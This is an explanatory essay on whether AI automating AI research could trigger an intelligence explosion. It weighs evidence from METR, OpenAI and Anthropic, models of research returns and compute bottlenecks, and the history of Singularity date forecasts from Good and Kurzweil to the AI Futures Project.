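AI research may be the first kind of skilled work that machines take over almost completely. It happens mostly on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies that would automate it know their own methods better than anyone else's. If machines restart the acceleration that ended in the economic series around 1970, it should show up first inside these companies.

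### The argument in 2010 and in 2026

The last step of Chalmers's 2010 argument goes from AI slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human to AI far more intelligent. It relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he points out that a fairly small difference in ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance.

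The philosopher David Thorstad rejects that step in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). A comparison between people can't show that the gains will keep their size through a long series of machines, each more able than the last. He also thinks that sustained acceleration is unusual enough to need very good evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect the opposite:

- good ideas get harder to find;
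- a process with many necessary parts tends to go at the pace of the slowest;
- physical limits on computing will eventually stop the growth;
- exponential growth in computing power has so far bought only steady, roughly linear gains in skills such as chess and weather forecasting.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, defend a narrower claim. The 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as academics with no stake in either company. By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software, because a company can put better software to work almost at once, while new chip factories take years. Their argument needs five premises:

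1. AI comes to do most AI research.
2. This multiplies the amount of research effort.
3. The returns to that effort, r, stay above 1.
4. Nothing else holds research back, whether a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, or the time that training takes.
5. The process lasts long enough to matter.

A tenfold speed-up that ended after two years would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition, but it would satisfy Chalmers's only if AI had by then gone far beyond the most intelligent people. Some of Thorstad's objections are therefore weaker against Chan and colleagues than against Chalmers.

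### How much of the work AI does

AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

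OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, finish the jobs researchers give them. In October, agents succeeded at an estimated 46 per cent of jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a training run, 35 per cent at launching one, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

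Researchers choose which jobs to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures understate the agents' improvement if staff now delegate harder jobs, and overstate it if staff have learned which jobs suit an agent.

Agents contribute much less to deciding what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August. The staff who refined OpenAI's two latest models after their initial training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. iXBT also quotes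 a researcher who believed he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

The first premise is therefore largely true of routine work in AI research, but mostly untrue of work that requires judgement. Rising success rates on well-defined jobs make further automation likely, but we can't predict from them when agents will become good at choosing research directions.

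### From more labour to faster progress

If AI reached the level of an expert researcher, a company could run a great many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from the roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. On a benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low.

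These estimates assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that all of OpenAI's capacity would be used for this, including the part that serves customers. But even a hundredth of the lowest estimate would be equivalent to 20,000 researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands.

More researchers can't always make up for less ability, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model treats some number of first-year computer science students as equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It is hard to believe that any number of these students could match him.

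The best evidence about what extra AI labour has achieved so far comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

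Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, not as a replacement.

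In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, progress would speed up by less than twelve times, because extra effort brings diminishing returns. With λ at 0.5, for example, twelve times the effort gives 3.5 times the progress, and less if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

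Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

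Anthropic has been less definite in public, describing the speed-up from AI in its August risk report as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

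Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated progress that either observed or expected acceleration can meet. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

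OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 per cent higher, but the two periods overlap, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison like METR's. Over a few months, agents' working time at OpenAI rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Some of that work may lead to progress later, but so far hours of agent time are a poor measure of progress.

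### Estimating the returns to research

Whether AI research could keep speeding itself up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, and evidence from chips and the wider economy supports him. But once software does the research, better software also supplies more research labour. When r is 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

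While progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and both rates have to come from historical data. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Their central values of r for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest central value and the only 90 per cent range that lies entirely above 1, from 1.1 to 3.2. The range is 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

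There are several reasons to doubt these numbers:

- **The count of authors may be wrong.** Language models borrowed important ideas from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the effort. A wider count would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language models.
- **Computing power grew at the same time.** Some methods that look like better software help only with large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings big gains at large scale and small ones at small scale. If computing power stopped growing, r would probably be lower than in the past.
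- **The efficiency in question is that of training.** The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how cheaply a finished model runs.
- **The estimates leave out some progress.** Most ignore improvements after the initial training, and they may undervalue AI that becomes more able rather than cheaper. Both would raise r.

What counts as effort can decide the answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes both researchers and the computers that run experiments, and assumes that this combined effort tripled each year. Training efficiency also roughly tripled each year, so r comes out at 1.

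Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly fully automated research would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

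That timing is much less certain than the claim that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, while most models, including Tadepalli's, assume that λ is at most 1. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but delays the tenfold speed-up to about two years and eight months. With the original values, the equation also reaches infinity only about two months after progress becomes ten times as fast, so it must fail very soon after the point where Chan and colleagues stop it, if not before.

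### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. In his model the tasks depend on one another, so neither capability nor efficiency can make up for the other.

If AI gets much cheaper to run but doesn't learn new tasks, research speeds up until the remaining human tasks limit it, and further savings then hardly help. If AI learns more and more tasks but never gets cheaper to run, the same computers have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Lowering the cost of running AI and expanding the range of tasks it can do therefore have separate returns, and acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns are above 1.

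Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency from four measurements. The main one is the cost of running a model that achieves a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which has fallen about threefold a year even without better hardware. Together, the four imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 0.92 to 0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just enough to supply the next doubling.

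He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. His figure for the returns to capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

The lower of the two returns limits the pace, so his baseline result is 1.07. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. The result also depends mainly on one poorly known quantity, how fast efficiency improves. No explosion occurs in the fifth of the draws where it improves most slowly,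 while one occurs in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

The efficiency figure is even less reliable than it looks, because its denominator, research effort, includes only people. If research effort tripled each year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, the returns to efficiency would be 0.84 instead of 1.07.

The capability figure depends on the assumption that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. OpenAI's success rates don't fit this assumption well, since agents succeed three times as often at monitoring training as at writing code for running models. If the remaining tasks are hard for reasons other than length, a longer time horizon will automate fewer of them than Tadepalli expects.

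On the other hand, his model could be too pessimistic, because it counts AI that chooses research directions better than the best people only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which could matter more than anything he includes. If a company suddenly had a million excellent researchers but no additional computers, they might choose experiments more carefully, or use tests on small models to learn what works in a large one. They might also spend most of their time waiting to use the computers.

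Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what it implies for fully automated research:

- **If σ is above 1**, labour can stand in for computing power, and an explosion requires only that r is above 1.
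- **If σ is below 1**, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress.
- **If σ is exactly 1**, more labour always helps, but the usual r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. If that share is a third, an r of 1.9 falls to about 0.6.

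They then estimated σ from 27 observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it for each employee. For every 1 per cent fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

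For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at nearly the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

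The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The companies' spending doesn't show whether they do. According to Whitfill and Wu, the first estimate uses better data, but if that estimate were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and it did.

They also had no real record of how much computing power went into research. They assumed that it was a third of what each company used for training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in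 the ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

Better records of the same kind might not be enough either, because the companies added staff, bought computers and built larger models at the same time. None of them had vastly more researchers and the same number of computers, which is the situation that matters here.

A company could create that situation on a small scale by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing what they achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers or twice the computing power. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question, what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of the team's computing power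 or 40 per cent of its staff. The researchers evidently value both computing power and labour, but their answers don't show what would happen if labour became almost free.

Better methods for learning from small experiments would ease the shortage. However, a single improvement, such as running experiments at a thousandth of full size, would give only a one-time gain. As models grew larger, AI would have to keep improving these methods.

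METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or algorithms would pose major obstacles at Anthropic in the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

### Data, difficult tasks and training time

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Companies have therefore turned to data that models generate. A model tries many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from the ones that work. This method works well for mathematics and code, and it should work well for much of AI research, where an agent can test a change and see whether training improves. It works less well for biology, because cells and patients respond slowly and the results are noisy.

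AI could get rapidly better at improving AI without improving nearly as fast at other things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that the feedback loop needs from the broad ones that affect the economy. Only the narrow ones have to accelerate for the loop to work. People outside AI companies might then see extraordinary results in mathematics and software but little change in medicine or construction.

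The loop also needs a steady supply of new problems for the models to practise on. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29 per cent of jobs that involved creating environments for training or testing models, one of their weakest results.

Tasks that AI can't do might also limit how much research speeds up, as Thorstad's point about the slowest part suggests. Suppose AI takes over 80 per cent of research work and people do the rest. If every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions, people can concentrate on the remaining fifth, and research becomes at most five times as fast. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption, in which more work on some tasks partly makes up for less work on others, the limit is about sixty times. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back. They reply that this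 limit keeps rising as long as automation continues, so the speed of automation matters more than whether it is complete.

Training the largest models can also take three months or more, and adding researchers does not let anyone use a model before it is trained. However, companies can improve a finished model several times with further training, and more efficient methods reach the same ability sooner. Ord showed that a lower limit on the length of each round of improvement rules out a literal singularity, but such a limit would not prevent a tenfold speed-up if each round brought large enough gains.

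### How long it could last

All sides agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because even the best software is limited by the hardware it runs on. They disagree about how much software can improve before then. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality has to double about eight and a half times, a 360-fold gain, for progress to become ten times as fast. There is precedent for a gain that large. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But AI companies were also buying many more computers during those years, so the record doesn't show that software could improve that much without more hardware.

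Some improvements run out much sooner. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, the best possible rewrite can only double the program's speed. Or suppose training has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one. Making that stage free would only halve the total cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows when the other parts dominate. Spurts seem especially likely now because AI agents are much better at some tasks than others.

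Physical limits on computing are a weaker objection to an explosion of this size than to an endless one, because they guarantee that growth will stop but give no reason to think it will stop before a 360-fold gain.

### A speed-up or a self-sustaining process

METR has observed progress at one company roughly double in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep getting faster even if the company stopped adding computers and people.

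A doubled rate is compatible with r above or below 1, since a sudden increase in research labour speeds up progress for a while even when r is below 1. Part of the recent increase in labour can't be repeated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. That share can't grow a hundredfold again once it is above 1 per cent.

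One test of the loop is how much research effort each improvement in AI adds. Even the linear gains Thorstad describes would make research effort grow exponentially if each gain added a fixed percentage to it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds some 6.5 points, so scores rise linearly while efficiency rises exponentially, much as he describes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that the loop sustains an acceleration if each point adds more than about 15 per cent to research effort.

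Its rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026 the company's models had gained 16 points and its staff reported working four times as fast, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would put the loop even further below the threshold. But the value for the most recent points could be higher than the average over all 16.

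In polls that METR collected, staff reported about twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as from an earlier one a few months before. At 15 per cent a point, a doubling takes five points. If the newer model is less than five points better, and if the polls measured research effort correctly, the loop would already be above the threshold. The second condition is very doubtful, so the polls are a reason to measure productivity properly, not evidence that an explosion has begun.

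The following measurements would help to distinguish the two cases.

| Measurement | Temporary speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software progress, after allowing for added computers and staff | Jumps, then drifts back down | Keeps rising from one generation of models to the next |
| Research effort gained per point on the capability index | Less than about 15 per cent | More than about 15 per cent |
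| Cost of running a model of fixed ability when research effort doubles | Falls by less than half | Falls by more than half |
| Results of teams with more AI labour but no more computing power | Soon level off | Keep improving |

The 15 per cent figure would change if better data changed the estimate of r. The third test measures only efficiency, which Tadepalli considers the more likely obstacle. Most of these measurements would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on spending on running agents. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such disclosures compulsory, and OpenAI has also called for AI companies to be required to publish signs of self-improvement.

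Those reports would have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included models available only to the company's staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

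## Dates worked out from trends and models

People published dates for the Singularity long before anyone could measure how much AI helps with AI research. Most who calculated a date chose a quantity that grows steadily, decided how much of it the Singularity would require, and extended the trend to that level. The earliest dates, however, relied more on judgement than on calculation.

### Good and Vinge

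Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This forecast allows for a nearly even chance of no such machine by 2000. His famous argument describes what would follow the first ultraintelligent machine and doesn't help predict when that machine will arrive.

Vinge knew in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had been making promises for thirty years. To avoid a forecast that always stays thirty years away, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range, which has four years left, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

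### Moravec's retina

Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does, then used the hardware trend to estimate when a computer would do as much. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well enough to write programs that did its job of finding edges and movement. In the late-1990s version of his estimate, matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

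According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. The dates differ mostly because they refer to different events. The 2010 date was for humanlike ability on a large, expensive computer, while the 2040 date was for the last of four generations of commercial robots, which he expected to match a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, at intervals of ten years. His 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power was also a tenth of his 1999 estimate, but that explains only about five years of the difference, because computers were getting roughly ten times faster every five years.

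Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second around 2005, as forecast, but none of them had humanlike intelligence, because nobody knew how to program it.

### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil has given two dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He based the first on a hardware estimate like Moravec's and a guess about software. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected a computer with the power of a human brain to cost $1,000 by about 2020, and brain scans to show researchers during the 2020s how to program such a computer. He allowed a few more years for a machine to pass for a person in conversation.

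The calculation for 2045 goes like this:

1. A brain does about 10^16 calculations a second.
2. Ten billion brains therefore do about 10^26.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second.
4. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
5. The computing power added in 2045 will therefore be about 10^35 calculations a second, a billion times that of all human brains.

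Kurzweil judged that the change would be profound enough to call the Singularity once the computing power added each year exceeded that of all human brains a billionfold. His date depends on this threshold, which cannot be derived from the mathematics because his growth curve has no singular point. On the same curves, the computing power added each year matches that of all human brains in the early 2030s and exceeds it a millionfold by about 2040. Someone who accepted all his data but set the threshold at equality would have dated the Singularity more than ten years earlier.

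The estimate of the brain's computing power, which critics often attack, matters much less. If $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second in 2020 and 10^26 in 2045, computing power per dollar doubles every nine months on average. At that pace, a thousandfold error in that estimate would shift the date by only seven and a half years.

The weak point is the pace Kurzweil assumed. He expected the doubling time to keep getting shorter, and it hasn't. In the mid-2020s, $1,000 of AI hardware bought about 10^14 or 10^15 operations a second, depending on their precision, and Epoch AI has found that operations per dollar for such chips double every two years or slightly more. Starting from 10^15 in 2025, reaching 10^26 takes 36 or 37 doublings, which at two years each puts step 3 in the 2090s.

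He could recover the date by also counting improvements in software. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as they recently have in training, and hardware kept improving at its present pace, together they would supply the missing factor by about 2043. But software would have to improve more than a hundred-million-fold, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) but changed what he expected to happen in 2045. He now defines the Singularity mainly as people expanding their intelligence millions of times by connecting their brains to computers. For ten billion people, a millionfold expansion takes about 10^32 calculations a second, a thousandth of the 2005 requirement. On his original curves, the lower requirement would have brought the Singularity forward by at least five years.

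### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much computing power it takes to run a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, corrected the main fault in this method by estimating how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. Modern AI systems learn what they can do during training, which uses far more computation than running them briefly. Cotra was forecasting the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as great an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

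Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One is a human upbringing. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10^24 in total. The anchor at the other extreme is the computation done by every nervous system since neurons first evolved, about 10^41 operations, because evolution had to "train" the human brain from nothing. Between the two, she estimated the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size, with different assumptions about how long the network must work on a task before it learns whether it succeeded. She gave most of her weight to these middle estimates.

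She then estimated when someone could afford each amount of computation. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the amount required about as often, and spending on the largest training run to double every two years. Together, these trends would make the largest affordable training run effectively about ten times bigger every two and a half years, until spending levels off. Even at that rate, it would take more than forty years to get from affording the computation in one human upbringing to affording that in all of evolution. Her median date was about 2050, and it depended heavily on the weights she chose.

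In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. One reason was that she had adopted a lower threshold, since AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the rest of the economy soon afterwards. By late 2026 she was working at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also said that the debate most needed far more and better evidence.

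Davidson built on Cotra's method with a model in which AI gradually takes over AI research tasks and so speeds up progress toward AGI. With his original 2023 settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating only the data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed.

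### How the AI Futures model works

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that when the scenario came out, 2027 was his single most likely year for AGI, but his median was 2028, and others on the team expected it later.

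In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario. The new one works as follows:

1. Start with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and measure how it grows with "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by gains from better algorithms.
2. Guess how long the time horizon must be before AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model calls such an AI an automated coder.
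3. Work out when effective compute will reach that level. Shortages of chips, money or staff delay the date, and AI's own help with research brings it forward.
4. From then on, track "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and human researchers are obsolete.
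5. Compare how quickly research taste improves with how quickly ideas get harder to find, and calculate how long it takes to reach superintelligence.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, to get a range of dates.

The second step is mostly guesswork. Kokotajlo wondered whether a time horizon of one month at 80 per cent reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. The date also depends on the shape of the trend. He assumed that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, which gave an automated coder in 2029. With an exponential trend and everything else the same, he got 2034, or 2030 if he used the faster doubling time of recent models.

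The fifth step determines whether there is an intelligence explosion. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones together take another fourteen months. In the median case of the December model, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so the tenth takes about five times as long as the first. In 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. More computers also help, so superintelligence can still arrive without an explosion, but it would arrive later.

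### Later dates in 2025

With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, the simplest version of the *AI 2027* model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The December model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year delay:

- about two years because AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding;
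- about one year because computing power and staff grow more slowly;
- about one year because research needs computers for experiments as well as labour;
- about one year from other changes to the settings.

Very little of this came from new evidence. The old model mistakenly left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before it could do all the coding.

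Press reports got parts of the revision wrong. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new headline dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, but slower growth in computing power and staff explains only about a fifth of it. The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complains that several newspapers took these dates for Kokotajlo's own, when the website showed Lifland's settings by default. Comparing the dates with 2027, which had been Kokotajlo's most likely year rather than his median, made the retreat look even larger. At the end of 2025, his median for the automated coder was about 2030, a year later than the model gave with his settings.

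### Much earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to the time horizon. Coding uplift, which the group prefers, is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

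This calculation is much easier to check than one based on time horizons, but it is very sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift was 1.04, from a METR study. If uplift starts there, the calculation gives almost four years. If uplift is already 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in April, and the excess doubles every three and a half months, it gives about nine months.

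Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizon, revenue and uplift all gave him basically the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three himself. The group said it had tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but admitted it might have favoured its existing views without noticing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three people working independently had each used one method.

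The largest change came in November, five days after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by then. All the team members now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

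They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
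| Keep only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last result was later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The other methods mostly leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

All five forecasts depend on recent developments at the leading AI companies. Most depend on Anthropic in particular, because they use METR's estimate, the company's automation figures or its employees' opinions. METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for it. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why their August model was wrong, so it is hard to know whether the corrected version is right.

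The group has also assumed since August that AI companies will go as fast as the technology allows. Its dates are therefore estimates of when a superhuman researcher would be possible without a deliberate slowdown. If a government stopped the largest training runs, the resulting delay would not prove the forecasts wrong.

Other forecasters moved the same way, though not all as far. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) puts the chance of one in 2027 at a little below 50 per cent and says it would be surprising to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

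### The case for wider ranges

The ranges around these medians are very wide. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2085. In January 2026, the middle 80 per cent of Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that such uncertainty is right, because nobody has the evidence to pin the date down. He thinks people should plan for the whole range of dates instead of a single year. Some work on AI risk is useful only if AI comes soon, while training new researchers or building institutions may take a decade to help. A community that expects AI in 2028 would give up the slower work and regret it if AI came in 2040.

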